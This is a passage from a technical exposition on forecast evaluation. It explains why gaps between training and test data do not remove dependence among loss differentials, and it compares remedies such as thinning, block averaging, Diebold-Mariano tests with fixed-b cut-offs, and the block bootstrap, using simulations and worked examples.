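| AR(1) coefficient | Steps until the correlation is below 0.05 | Scored targets left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 184 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 160 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 0 |

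To score 160 targets with a coefficient of 0.99, the forecaster would have to end the training data at time 530 instead of 800. In a random walk, observations far into the series stay highly correlated across any practical gap. The stronger the dependence, the more training data the forecaster has to give up to remove it, and coefficients near 1 are common in economic series.

Li suggests a shorter gap, equal to the horizon plus two or three times the dependence scale. This scale can be taken as the number of steps over which the autocorrelation halves. With a coefficient of 0.9 and h = 1, the gap is 14 to 21 steps, and the correlation across it is still between 0.11 and 0.22.

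A long gap also changes what the forecaster measures. With daily data and a gap of 299 days, every model in the test is at least ten months old, though in practice someone would probably have refitted it by then. If the series drifts, the model's losses will be larger in the test than in practice, and the increase may differ between the two forecasts. A method that adjusts its level from recent inputs may still forecast well with old parameters, while one with a fixed level does not.

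Shortening the training data to make room for the gap can also bias the comparison. Complex models usually need more data to reach their best accuracy, so, as Li points out, comparisons on much smaller training sets tend to favour simple models. Forecasts for the period inside the gap are also not scored. If one forecast fails badly during a short crisis that falls within the gap, no later calculation can recover that information.

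### From h-block cross-validation to purging and embargo

Statisticians first used gaps to modify cross-validation, which tests on each part of the sample in turn and trains on the rest, including later data. Zheng (2019), in *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD*, credits the idea to several statisticians of the late 1980s and early 1990s. The best-known version is the h-block cross-validation of Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994), which tests on one observation at a time and removes the h observations on either side of it from the training data. This h is unrelated to the forecast horizon.

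*Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors* (2023) says the gap is meant to nearly eliminate the bias from dependence between training and test sets. Burman and colleagues proposed making h, the number of observations removed on each side of the test data, a fixed proportion of the sample. At 5%, a sample of 1,000 would lose 50 observations on each side. Zheng reports that others required the proportion to shrink to zero as the sample grows. Even in this two-sided setting, dependence does not always make a gap necessary. According to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009), Burman and Nolan proved in 1992 that, in one specific framework, unmodified cross-validation is asymptotically optimal for a stationary Markov process.

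Racine (2000), in *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, showed that h-block cross-validation does not reliably select the smallest correct model, however large the sample, and tends to select larger ones. Racine's remedy, hv-block cross-validation, keeps the gaps but replaces the single test observation with a block of 2v + 1 consecutive ones. The test block must become much larger than the training set as the sample grows.

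Racine believed that hv-block made the choice of model consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the best model approaches 1 as the sample grows. The argument relied on an earlier proof for designs in which every pair of observations appears together in the same number of test sets. Zheng showed that hv-block is not such a design. With ten observations and v = 1, there are eight possible test blocks. The first observation is in one of them and a middle observation is in three, while distant observations never appear together. In Racine's simulations, hv-block still performed better than h-block in large samples, but its theoretical consistency was an open question in 2019.

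Neither method was meant to supply independent differentials for a paired test. The 2v + 1 observations in an hv-block test set are consecutive, so their losses can be as strongly related as any others in the series.

López de Prado's *Advances in Financial Machine Learning* (2018) brought gaps into finance under the names purging and embargo. Financial targets often cover several periods. If the target is the return over the next 20 days, the target for day 100 covers days 101 to 120 and the target for day 101 covers days 102 to 121. These targets share 19 daily returns, and Li calculates that their correlation is 0.95 even if the daily returns are independent. Purging removes training rows whose targets overlap with those in the test set. An embargo removes further training rows immediately after the test set, where the series is still influenced by test-set values. In skfolio's *CombinatorialPurgedCV*,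 a Python routine based on the book, the purge setting removes rows on both sides of a test set, while the embargo setting removes only rows after it.

### Whether a forward split needs a longer gap

When all the training data come before the test data, an embargo removes nothing, and purging reduces to skipping h − 1 origins. A strictly forward split arguably needs no larger gap, although Li recommends a longer one in practice. At every test origin, the fitted model depends only on data that already exist, so its loss is the loss a forecaster would have had. The training and test data are dependent, but the same dependence would be present in use. Someone who fits a model on data up to today and forecasts tomorrow benefits from the resemblance between the two days, and a test that removes this benefit understates the model's accuracy.

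In the toy example in the tscv documentation, a gap exposes a wrong rule and so seems useful, but a longer test period exposes the rule without a gap. The rule forecasts the fifth point correctly, but one success is too little evidence for it. On points five to nine, it fails three times out of five.

The argument for a longer gap is stronger when the forecaster instead wants to know how a model will do at a typical later time, long after it was last fitted. Li also needs a gap longer than the dependence lasts to study how accuracy improves with the amount of training data, because that analysis defines accuracy as the expected loss on an independent test point. Even then, a long test period reduces the need for a gap. With a coefficient of 0.9, only the first few dozen of 200 scored forecasts are close enough to the training data for the dependence to matter much.

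With a forward split at h = 1, each loss minus its expected value given the past is a martingale difference, and this requires no assumption about how fast dependence fades. The same is true of d_t, so d_t is the sum of its expected value given the past and an unpredictable remainder. That expected value can still change from day to day, as in the AR(1) example, so runs of wins remain possible.

### Why a gap leaves the loss differentials dependent

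Hold the two fitted models fixed. Both forecasts of the observation at time t use the inputs at times t − h − p + 1 to t − h, and their losses compare the forecasts with the observation at t. The differential is therefore

d_t = f(y_{t−h−p+1}, …, y_t),

where y_t is the series and f is the same function at every t. A test period that starts at time s and has n scored targets gives the differentials d_s to d_{s+n−1}. Together these are a fixed function of n + p + h − 1 consecutive observations. If the series is stationary, the joint distribution of that many consecutive observations is the same wherever they start, so the joint distribution of the n differentials does not depend on s.

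Lengthening the gap by g steps changes only s, which becomes s + g. The autocorrelations of d_t, the correlations between signs, and the long-run variance all stay the same, so the true size of a sign test or signed-rank test on n differentials does too.

For example, let the series be a Gaussian AR(1) with mean zero and coefficient 0.9. Forecast A is always 1, forecast B is always −1, and the loss is squared error. The loss difference is then d_t = (y_t − 1)² − (y_t + 1)² = −4y_t. The two forecasts are equally accurate and d_t is symmetric about zero, but its autocorrelation at one step is 0.9, the same as the series. In a long test period, the variance of the number of positive differences is about 13 times its binomial value, and a nominal 5% sign test rejects the true null hypothesis about 59% of the time. Neither forecast uses training data, so this rejection rate is the same whether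 the test period starts one step or 299 steps after the end of a training set.

In practice, the forecaster estimates the models from training data, which also carry information about the test period, rather than fixing them in advance. A longer gap makes the training data less informative about the test period. The distribution of the test observations given the training data moves closer to the stationary one, so the result for fixed models becomes more accurate. The dependence among the d_t then approaches its stationary level, which is zero only for special pairs of forecasts. If the series is not stationary, a later test period may have more or less dependence, but this is because the series has changed, not because the test period is further from the training data.

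*Testing Clustered Equal Predictive Ability with Unknown Clusters* (Akgün, Pirotte and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that uses a gap and also deals with dependence inside the test period. The test compares two forecasts across many series, such as exchange rates, when one forecast may be better for some groups and worse for others. The groups are unknown, so the researcher clusters the series by their average loss differentials. Testing the groups on the same data would exaggerate the differences, because the clustering algorithm chooses groups that differ. In the split-sample version of the test, the researcher forms the groups on the first part of the record, leaves a gap, and tests on the rest whether each group has an average differential of zero.

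The theory requires the β-mixing coefficient to fall at least geometrically with distance. The gap must grow without limit as the record gets longer, but more slowly than the record. For example, it could be the square root of the number of time points, which is 10 for a record of 100 and 100 for a record of 10,000. A gap of constant length would not be enough, because an autoregression is never exactly independent of its past at any fixed distance. With a growing gap, Akgün and colleagues can replace the test data with a copy that has the same distribution but is independent of the data before the gap. The probability that the copy differs from the real data is at most the mixing coefficient at the gap, which goes to zero as the gap grows.

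This lets the researcher treat the groups as if they had been chosen in advance. It does not make the remaining differentials independent, and the test statistic still divides by an estimate of the long-run variance computed inside the test sample. The division of the record is also arbitrary, the test uses only part of the data, and if the relative accuracy of the forecasts changes over time, the result applies only to the later part.

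### Refitting, and what the test compares

Many forecasters refit their models as the origin moves forward. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that test observations from one round then become training observations in the next. This is valid as long as each model uses only data available at its origin, so the h − 1 rule applies at every refit. A single buffer at the start has no lasting effect. In the example with 1,000 observations, a model refitted at time 900 can train on observations 801 to 812 and on most of the targets already scored.

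Suppose the forecaster refits at every origin on a rolling window of the latest m observations. Each differential is then a fixed function of m + h consecutive observations, so the stationarity argument still applies and a later start leaves the dependence unchanged. Refitting can, however, change the amount of dependence. A model that adapts to a shift in the series has shorter runs of losses than one that is never updated. But neighbouring windows share m − 1 observations, so their models have nearly the same estimation errors. With m = 800, this can make differentials hundreds of steps apart dependent. A gap between each window and its origin makes the models older, which may increase or decrease the dependence, but the windows still overlap just as much.

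Refitting also changes what the test compares. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, distinguish a forecasting model from a forecasting method, which also includes the estimation procedure and the choice of data to fit on. A good model can forecast badly if its parameters are estimated imprecisely. With a rolling window, each method produces many fitted models and the test compares the methods, but a single split produces only one fitted model from each method, so the test can only compare those two models.

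The difference matters even when the data are independent. Let each y_t be normal with mean 0.1 and variance 1. Forecast A is always zero, and forecast B is the average of 100 training observations. Averaged over training sets, both have an expected squared error of 1.01, because A's bias and B's estimation error each add 0.01. But B's forecast is fixed once it has been trained. If the training average is 0.1, B's expected squared error is lower than A's by 0.01 at every test point, and if it is 0.3, B's is higher by 0.03. In either case, a test will reject equal accuracy if the test period is long enough.

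That rejection is correct for the two fitted models but wrong for the two methods. Over repeated training sets, all the d_t in a test period depend on the same training average, so they are positively correlated however far apart they are. Cai found that more observations make the sign test worse under this pattern of correlation. A gap can't help, because the training and test data are already independent.

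Large-sample tests have the same difficulty. *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019) found that Giacomini and White's test of equal average accuracy is not valid, even in large samples, when the forecaster fits the models only once. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gave a counterexample in which the test statistic grows without limit even though the null hypothesis is true.

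Rolling windows avoid that problem but bring others. The main null hypothesis of Giacomini and White is that d_t has an expected value of zero given everything known at the forecast origin. Under this hypothesis, the differentials are a martingale difference sequence at h = 1 and are uncorrelated from lag h onward at longer horizons, so the researcher can ignore autocovariances at those lags. The theory requires the estimation window to stay finite, so it does not cover a training set that grows with every round, as in scikit-learn's example.

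This null hypothesis is very hard to satisfy. Under squared error, unless the two forecasts are identical, their midpoint must equal the expected outcome at every step, much as fair signs require the midpoint to equal the median. In an AR(1), the expected outcome depends only on the latest value, but forecasts from fitted models also depend on older observations in the window, and their midpoint would still have to equal the expected outcome every time. *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* proves that the hypothesis cannot hold when the forecaster estimates the models on a rolling window. The researcher can still test whether average accuracy is equal, but equal average accuracy does not limit the autocorrelation of d_t. In McCracken's 2019 simulations of this test with rolling windows, estimating the long-run variance sometimes required autocovariances at a very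 large number of lags.

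## Ways to restore a valid test within the test period

A forecaster with dependent loss differentials can thin or average them until the sign test and signed-rank test apply. Alternatively, the forecaster can keep them all and use a test that estimates their dependence. Both approaches require the dependence to fade well within the test period.

### Keeping every h-th differential

If d_t is dependent only up to lag h − 1, differentials h or more steps apart are independent. The forecaster can then keep every h-th value and use the standard tables for either test. With h = 3 and a first scored target at time 815, one subseries consists of times 815, 818, 821 and so on, and the other two start at 816 and 817.

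Diebold and Lopez suggest testing one subseries at the full level α. The test is exact but discards the other subseries. The forecaster has to choose the subseries before seeing the results, because picking the most favourable of three gives three chances of a false rejection.

To use all the data, the forecaster can test every subseries at level α/h and reject equal accuracy if any of the h tests rejects. The probability of at least one false rejection is at most the sum of the h tests' false-rejection probabilities (the Bonferroni inequality), so the overall size is at most α, however strongly the subseries depend on one another.

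The Bonferroni test usually rejects less often than its level allows. With h = 3 and α = 5%, each test has a level of 1.67%. If the subseries were independent, the overall size would be 4.9%. But the same surprises affect forecasts in different subseries, so the tests tend to reject together. If they always agreed, the size would be 1.67%. Diebold and Lopez note that the procedure stays conservative even in large samples.

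It also doesn't pool the evidence across subseries. Suppose B wins 39 of the 62 forecasts in each of three subseries. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.056 for each, which is not significant at 5% for a single test or at 1.67% for each of three tests. In total, B wins 117 of 186 forecasts. If the d_t are Gaussian with autocorrelations of 2/3 and 1/3 at lags 1 and 2, like the errors of optimal three-step forecasts of a random walk, the standard deviation of the total count is about 10.5. The 117 wins are 2.3 standard deviations above the expected 93, which would be significant at the 5% level.

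Choosing the spacing from h also assumes that the forecasts are close to optimal. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, compared a no-change forecast of US unemployment with the Survey of Professional Forecasters. For forecasts of the current quarter, the rule implies no autocorrelation in d_t. Over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016, the autocorrelation was 0.665 at a lag of one quarter and 0.298 at two, mainly because the errors of the no-change forecast were strongly autocorrelated. In such cases the forecaster has to base the spacing on the dependence in d_t.

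### A budget of 188 forecasts

Suppose d_t is a Gaussian AR(1) with coefficient 0.5 over the 188 one-step forecasts that remain after a 12-value buffer. The dependence never disappears completely, but values five steps apart have a correlation of only 0.03. Keeping every fifth value leaves 37 or 38, depending on the starting point.

The sizes in the table are large-sample values for tests at the 5% level. The last column gives the power of a two-sided test of the mean that uses the correct variance, when B's average advantage is 0.35 standard deviations of d_t.

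| Buffer | Values kept | Number | Correlation between neighbours | Effective sample size for the mean | Size of sign test | Size of signed-rank test | Power with correct variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | all | 188 | 0.5 | 63 | 20% | 25% | 79% |
| 24 | all | 176 | 0.5 | 59 | 20% | 25% | 77% |
| 12 | every 2nd | 94 | 0.25 | 57 | 10% | 13% | 75% |
| 12 | every 5th | 38 | 0.03 | 36 | 5.5% | 5.7% | 55% |
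| 12 | every 10th | 19 | 0.001 | 19 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 33% |

Doubling the buffer removes 12 forecasts and leaves the size of both tests unchanged. Doubling the spacing from one to two roughly halves the size of both tests and loses little information, because neighbouring differentials are largely redundant. Doubling the spacing from five to ten lowers the size by less than one percentage point but reduces power from 55% to 33%.

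Stronger dependence can make spacing impractical. With a coefficient of 0.9, the correlation takes 33 steps to fall to 0.03, so only six of the 188 values remain. The sign test can then reject at the 5% level only if all six have the same sign.

Even a valid test may need more forecasts than are available. Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, simulated how much smaller one method's mean squared error has to be for a one-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. With 160 forecasts, an autocorrelation of 0.5 in each method's errors, and a correlation of 0.5 between the two methods' errors, the ratio of the larger mean squared error to the smaller had to exceed 1.33, a reduction of about 25%. When the correlation between the methods' errors was 0.9, a ratio of 1.16 was enough. Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 forecasts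 to be significant.

### Averaging within blocks

The forecaster can keep every value by dividing the test period into q blocks of consecutive differentials and treating the q block means as independent observations. Ibragimov and Müller proposed an ordinary t-test on these means, with q − 1 degrees of freedom. According to *Randomization Inference* (2024), a survey of tests that rearrange data or flip signs, this works in large samples if the block means are approximately normal and independent and have the same expected value. Their variances may differ, although the t-test can then be very conservative. Canay and colleagues instead recompute the statistic under every combination of signs for the block means, which gave more power in their simulations.

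To reduce correlation by the same amount, blocks must be much longer than the spacing between individual differentials, because the last value of one block is still next to the first value of the following block and averaging only dilutes their influence. In the AR(1) example, differentials five steps apart have a correlation of 0.03, but the means of neighbouring five-value blocks have a correlation of 0.17. The correlation falls to 0.08 with blocks of ten and to 0.03 with blocks of 23.

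The 188 forecasts divide into eight blocks of 23, with four values left over. At the advantage used in the table, the t-test on the eight block means has a power of about 65%, compared with 55% for every fifth value. The sign test on the same means has a power of only about 25%, because it rejects only if all eight have the same sign, and B has an 84% chance of a positive mean in each block.

Using fewer, longer blocks makes the block means closer to independent but reduces the test's power. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, an R package for comparing forecasts, simulated 1,000 one-step forecasts with dependent differentials. After they adjusted the cut-offs so that each test had the correct size, the t-test on block means detected a real difference in 19% of samples with two blocks, 57% with five and 71% with ten. The best tests on the full series detected it in about 81%.

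Averaging also changes the hypothesis if d_t is skewed. Suppose d_t is +1 with probability 0.8 and −4 with probability 0.2, independently each day. B wins on 80% of days, but the average losses are equal. Over blocks of five days, B wins 56% of the blocks that are not tied, and over blocks of 20 days it wins 53%. Averages over long blocks are nearly symmetric around the mean, so a sign test on them is approximately a test of equal average loss. Spacing the differentials is therefore better than averaging them for a researcher who wants to know which forecast is usually closer.

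### The Diebold-Mariano test

The test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995 uses every differential and corrects the standard error of their mean. Let d̄ be the mean of the d_t, and let γ̂_j be their sample autocovariance at lag j, with γ̂_0 the sample variance. The statistic is

DM = d̄ / √(σ̂²/T), where σ̂² = γ̂_0 + 2 Σ w_j γ̂_j.

The estimate σ̂² of the long-run variance depends on how many autocovariances the forecaster includes and on their weights w_j. In large samples, the forecaster compares DM with the normal cut-off of 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level.

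Diebold and Mariano gave full weight to lags 1 to h − 1 and none to the rest. At h = 1, this leaves only the variance, γ̂_0. For the ten days in the demand table, d̄ is 6.3 and γ̂_0 is 30.4, so DM = 6.3/√3.04 = 3.6, which is highly significant. But this calculation omits the autocorrelation at a lag of one day, which is 0.68. Bartlett weights, which decline linearly with the lag, are a common alternative. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3 on the first two lags, σ̂² rises to 63.7 and DM falls to 2.5.

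Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction for short test periods. It multiplies DM by

√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T) / T]

and takes the cut-off from a t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom. With T = 40 and h = 4, the factor is 0.91. For the ten days it is 0.95, which reduces the statistic from 3.6 to 3.4, still well above the cut-off of 2.26. The correction allows for a small T but does not supply any missing autocovariances.

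Researchers still combine h − 1 lags with this correction. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) does so with between 204 and 208 forecasts when comparing machine-learning models with the Phillips curve, an economic model that links inflation to unemployment. With that many forecasts, the small-sample factor is close to one at short horizons, so the result depends mainly on whether d_t is autocorrelated beyond lag h − 1.

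### Negative variance estimates

When h is greater than 1, the h − 1 rule can produce a negative variance estimate. The sample autocovariances at all positive lags add up to −γ̂_0/2, because the calculation subtracts the sample mean from each value. Positive autocovariances at short lags therefore force negative ones at longer lags. If the ten demand differentials came from eight-step forecasts, the rule would include seven lags and σ̂² would be −1.1.

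Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, measured how often the long-run variance estimate is negative. In simulations with h = 6 and no actual serial correlation, it was negative in 42% of samples of 8, 22% of samples of 16 and 1.7% of samples of 64. They also cite published studies with 18 and 24 forecasts that reported negative estimates.

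Diebold and Mariano suggested treating a negative variance estimate as zero, which makes the statistic infinite, so the test automatically rejects. In the simulations, this raised the size of a nominal 10% test to as much as 47%. Counting negative estimates as non-rejections kept the size to about 16% at most but reduced power.

For horizons beyond one step, Harvey and his co-authors recommend a test that Coroneo and Iacone adapted to forecast comparisons. The test estimates the long-run variance from the m slowest cycles in d_t, where m is the cube root of T rounded down, and uses a t distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. This variance estimate cannot be negative. For one-step forecasts, Harvey and his co-authors recommend the 1997 correction, but the one-step errors they simulated had no serial correlation, so the recommendation does not extend to one-step differentials like those in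 the AR(1) example.

### Cut-offs that allow for an uncertain variance

Including more lags captures more of the dependence but makes σ̂² noisier, and the normal cut-off treats σ̂² as if it were exact. Fixed-smoothing methods use a higher cut-off that depends on how many lags the forecaster includes. In the version for Bartlett weights, called fixed-b, b is the bandwidth (the lag at which the weights reach zero) divided by T. The 5% cut-off is approximately

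1.96 + 2.97b + 0.42b² − 0.53b³.

In the ten-day example, the weights reach zero at lag 3, so b = 0.3 and the cut-off is 2.87. The statistic of 2.5 exceeds the normal cut-off but not this one, so the choice of cut-off changes the test's result. Ten points are too few to rely on either approximation.

For the 188 forecasts, a common rule sets the bandwidth at 5. In the AR(1) example, the variance estimate then averages about 2.1 times the variance of d_t, while the true long-run variance is 3 times the variance of d_t. This shortfall alone would raise the size of a 5% test to about 10%. Shin and Schor's package for fixed-b tests sets the bandwidth by default at 1.3√T, rounded up, which gives 18. The variance estimate then averages about 2.5 times the variance of d_t, and the cut-off for a 5% test is 2.25.

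Shin and Schor's simulations show that the wider bandwidth needs the higher cut-off. With 75 twelve-step forecasts and a nominal level of 5%, the original Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true null hypothesis in 16.0% of samples, and the version with the 1997 correction in 10.8%. With Bartlett weights and the wide bandwidth, the rejection rate was 11.8% using the normal cut-off and 5.2% using the fixed-b cut-off.

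The choice of test can change a published conclusion. Shin and Schor compared the professional survey with a no-change forecast for current-quarter US output growth from 2007 to 2016, which gives 40 differentials. The original test gave a statistic of 2.79 and rejected equal accuracy. The fixed-b statistic was 2.26, against a cut-off of about 2.64, and a t-test on five block means gave 2.15, against a cut-off of 2.78, so neither rejected. The fixed-b test rejected only at bandwidths of 1, 2 and 3. Shin and Schor recommend relying on the fixed-smoothing results when the methods disagree. These tests have limited power in such short periods, so a failure to reject does not show that the forecasts are equally accurate.

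Strong dependence can defeat even these corrections if it lasts for a large part of the test period.

### The block bootstrap

A forecaster can also obtain the cut-off by resampling. The block bootstrap joins randomly chosen blocks of consecutive differentials into a new series of length T, which preserves most of the short-range dependence. The forecaster generates many such series and computes the statistic for each, subtracting the original d̄ from the new series' mean so that the null hypothesis holds. The 5% cut-off is the value that the absolute statistic exceeds in 5% of the resampled series.

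Coroneo and Iacone used a block bootstrap with random block lengths, in which blocks that run past the end of the series continue from its beginning. In their simulations of one-step forecasts, with 40 and 120 differentials, it had the correct size and about the same power as the fixed-smoothing tests. The user must still choose the average block length. Short blocks break up the dependence, but a short test period contains few long blocks that differ much from one another.

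### Stationarity and changing accuracy

The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that d_t is covariance stationary, meaning that its mean and variance are constant and its autocovariances depend only on the time between observations. Diebold accepts that this is never exactly true but considers it a useful approximation in many cases. Forecasters try to remove predictable errors, which makes extreme persistence less likely. He recommends plotting d_t and testing it for trends and breaks.

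If relative accuracy varies with a known condition, the forecaster can include that condition in the test. Diebold points out that the DM statistic is the t-statistic from regressing d_t on a constant, with a standard error that allows for autocorrelation. Adding a variable for recessions, for example, tests whether B's advantage depends on the business cycle.

Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, considered a mean difference that changes over time. Suppose A is better by one unit in the first half of the test period and B is better by one unit in the second. The average difference is zero, but the shift affects the standard variance estimate in the same way as very persistent dependence. As the sample grows, the estimate increases without limit and the size of the test falls to zero. The test also loses power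 against real differences in average accuracy. To correct this, they subtract a local average from d_t before estimating the long-run variance.

Whether to use the modified test depends on what the researcher wants to conclude. The test concerns average accuracy over the scored period and treats the changes in accuracy within that period as given. If similar shifts will recur at unpredictable times, another period could have a different mix of good and bad spells for each forecast. A researcher who wants to generalise to such periods should keep that uncertainty in the standard error.

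### The hypothesis behind each test

With spacing, the sign test still tests for a zero median, and the signed-rank test for symmetry about zero. The Diebold-Mariano test, with any of these variance estimates or cut-offs, tests for a zero mean. The signed-rank null corresponds to the Diebold-Mariano null only if d_t is symmetric, although Diebold and Lopez say that the two correspond precisely.

In the skewed example, where d_t is +1 on 80% of days and −4 on the rest, the mean is zero and a Diebold-Mariano test should reject only about 5% of the time. With enough days, the sign test and the signed-rank test will both reject in favour of B. The signed-rank test rejects because two randomly chosen differentials have a positive sum 64% of the time. All three results would be correct. Someone whose costs are proportional to the loss needs to test the mean, while someone who only needs the closer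 forecast each day needs to test the sign.

### Checking for remaining dependence

After spacing or averaging, the forecaster can check the remaining values for autocorrelation. For the sign test, the autocorrelations of the signs matter more than those of the d_t, since the test can be valid when only the sizes are dependent. For the Diebold-Mariano test, the forecaster should look for autocorrelation beyond the included lags. Diebold and Lopez describe a joint test by Cumby and Huizinga of whether any autocorrelation beyond lag h − 1 differs from zero. A joint test can detect several autocorrelations that are each too small to detect individually.

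A non-significant result is weak evidence of independence when the test period is short. With 38 values, the standard error of an autocorrelation is about 0.16, so an estimate must exceed 0.32 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. If the values follow an AR(1) with coefficient 0.2, the true size of a 5% t-test is about 11%, and that of the sign test is about 9%. A check of the first autocorrelation would detect this dependence only about 23% of the time, and a check of the signs about 12% of the time.

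The forecaster can check a spacing of five more precisely by estimating the autocorrelation at lag 5 from all 188 differentials, which gives 183 pairs instead of 37. In the AR(1) example, this reduces the standard error of the estimate to about 0.09. The forecaster can then see whether the test's conclusion would hold if the true autocorrelation were near the upper end of the plausible range. For 38 spaced values, an autocorrelation of 0.2 would make the standard error of the mean about 22% larger than the independence formula gives, so a t-statistic of 2.2 would fall to 1.8.

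## Simulations of paired tests under known dependence

In a simulation, the researcher sets how dependent the loss differentials are and whether the two forecasts are equally accurate, both of which are unknown in a real test period. A program generates perhaps 10,000 artificial test periods in which the average losses are equal and d_t has a chosen pattern of dependence, and the researcher counts how often the test rejects. If the true size is 5%, the rejection rate over 10,000 repetitions will usually lie between 4.6% and 5.4%, so a rate of 7% is too high to be due to chance.

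### Correlation over time and between forecasts

Diebold and Mariano (1995), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, wanted tests that allow forecast errors to be correlated over time and with each other, and evaluated their large-sample test and exact tests for small samples. Coroneo and Iacone (2025), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, cite those results and a 1999 study by Clark as evidence that the large-sample test can have rather poor size in short test periods.

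The sign test is exact when the signs are independent. When they have a simple form of dependence, a forecaster can calculate the test's true size over a short test period without simulation. Suppose B wins with probability 2/3 after a win and 1/3 after a loss, and the test rejects when either forecast wins at least nine of ten days. The probability that B wins all ten is ½ × (2/3)⁹, or 1.3%, and the probability that it wins exactly nine is 3.9%. Adding the same probabilities for losses gives a size of 10.4%, compared with 2.1% for independent signs. The large-sample formula gives 17% for this dependence, against a nominal 5%. The size is lower over ten days because the number of wins must be a whole number, so no cutoff gives exactly 5% under independence, but the test still rejects about five times as often as it would with independent signs.

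Gilleland, Hering and colleagues (2018), in *Testing the tests*, simulated losses that were correlated both between forecasts and over time, with weather forecasts and climate models in mind. They compared paired tests with two-sample tests, which treat the two sets of losses as unrelated. *Comparing Forecast Skill* shows that ignoring the correlation between forecasts biases the result towards finding no difference. Ignoring dependence over time biases it towards finding one.

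The two-sample test ignores both the correlation between the two forecasts' losses and the correlation of each loss over time, and these mistakes can cancel. If each forecast's loss follows an AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, and the losses of A and B have a correlation of c on the same day, the true variance of the average difference is 3(1 − c) times the variance given by the two-sample formula. At c = 2/3 the formula is right and the test has the correct size, while the ordinary paired t-test rejects about 26% of the time. At c = 0.9 the two-sample test almost never rejects. A simulation that varied only one of the two correlations could therefore make either test look better than it is.

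Gilleland and colleagues also included a z-test with a first-order correction for dependence. The usual correction multiplies the variance by (1 + r)/(1 − r), where r is the autocorrelation at lag 1, which is correct for an AR(1) process. If d_t instead has an autocorrelation of 0.1 at each of the first ten lags and none beyond, the factor is 1.22 instead of 3, and the test still rejects a true null hypothesis about 21% of the time. For overlapping two-step errors with r = 0.5 and no correlation beyond lag 1, the factor is 3 instead of 2, and the size falls to about 1.6%.

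In their simulations, the Hering-Genton test was the most robust across different types and strengths of dependence. This relative of the Diebold-Mariano test fits a smooth curve to the autocovariances. Bootstrap methods that allow for dependence over time also did well, but needed large samples to be accurate. Vavra (2015) reports more favourable results for a bootstrap version of the Diebold-Mariano test, with very good size and reasonable power in finite samples. Coroneo and Iacone read a 2017 study by Khalaf and Saunders as suggesting that even the bootstrap is reliable only when dependence is not too strong for the sample length.

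### Strongly dependent differentials

Coroneo and Iacone simulated a series with a constant part and a persistent part:

y_t = α + x_{t−1} + u_t, where x_t = φx_{t−1} + ε_t.

The shocks u_t and ε_t are independent and standard normal. Forecast A is x_{t−1} and leaves out the constant. Forecast B is α and ignores the persistent part. Their errors are α + u_t and x_{t−1} + u_t, so under squared error

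d_t = α² − x²_{t−1} + 2(α − x_{t−1})u_t.

Average losses are equal when α² equals the variance of x, which is 1/(1 − φ²). A's errors are biased but uncorrelated over time. All the autocorrelation in d_t comes from the x² term, which B's errors contribute. It is weaker than the autocorrelation of x because squaring reduces it and the last term adds noise. At φ = 0.9, d_t has a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.46, about the same as in the earlier AR(1) example, but its autocorrelation decays more slowly as the lag increases.

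The table gives rejection rates for Diebold-Mariano tests at the 5% level with Bartlett weights and fixed-b cut-offs, from 10,000 repetitions. A bandwidth of 2 includes only the first autocovariance, at half weight. The third column is a large-sample calculation for that bandwidth. In the last column, A's average loss is lower by 1, so the test should reject.

| φ | Autocorrelation of d_t at lag 1 | Calculated size, bandwidth 2 | Simulated size, T = 50, bandwidth 2 | Simulated size, T = 100, bandwidth 2 | Simulated size, T = 100, bandwidth 10 | Rejections when A is better, T = 100, bandwidth 10 |
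|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4% | 5.5% | 4.8% | 4.4% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 5% | 6.9% | 6.0% | 4.7% | 82.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 11% | 13.4% | 12.5% | 7.8% | 23.7% |
| 0.85 | 0.34 | 21% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 12.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 31% | 35.3% | 35.0% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.65 | 49% | 55.6% | 54.7% | 30.9% | 26.6% |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 77% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 64.5% | 64.1% |

When φ = 0.9, the long-run variance is 5.84 times the variance of d_t, but an estimate with a bandwidth of 2 is only 1.46 times that variance. The statistic therefore has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, so a cut-off of 2.02 is only about one standard deviation from zero. The simulated rates are a few points higher than the rates calculated this way, probably because variance estimates tend to be too small in short samples and because d_t is skewed.

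Doubling the test period from 50 to 100 forecasts barely changes the test's size at a fixed bandwidth, as the large-sample formula implies. A longer test period helps only if the forecaster also widens the bandwidth. When the bandwidth is the square root of T, the size at φ = 0.9 falls from 22.9% with 50 forecasts to 18.0% with 100.

Coroneo and Iacone gave both forecasts the parameter values they would have with unlimited training data, so a gap could not lower any of these rejection rates.

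These results do not carry over directly to the sign test, because equal average losses do not make the median of d_t zero here. As φ approaches one, the noise becomes negligible and d_t is positive whenever x is within one standard deviation of its mean. B is then closer about 68% of the time, although its average loss equals A's.

### Why power falls and false rejections take over

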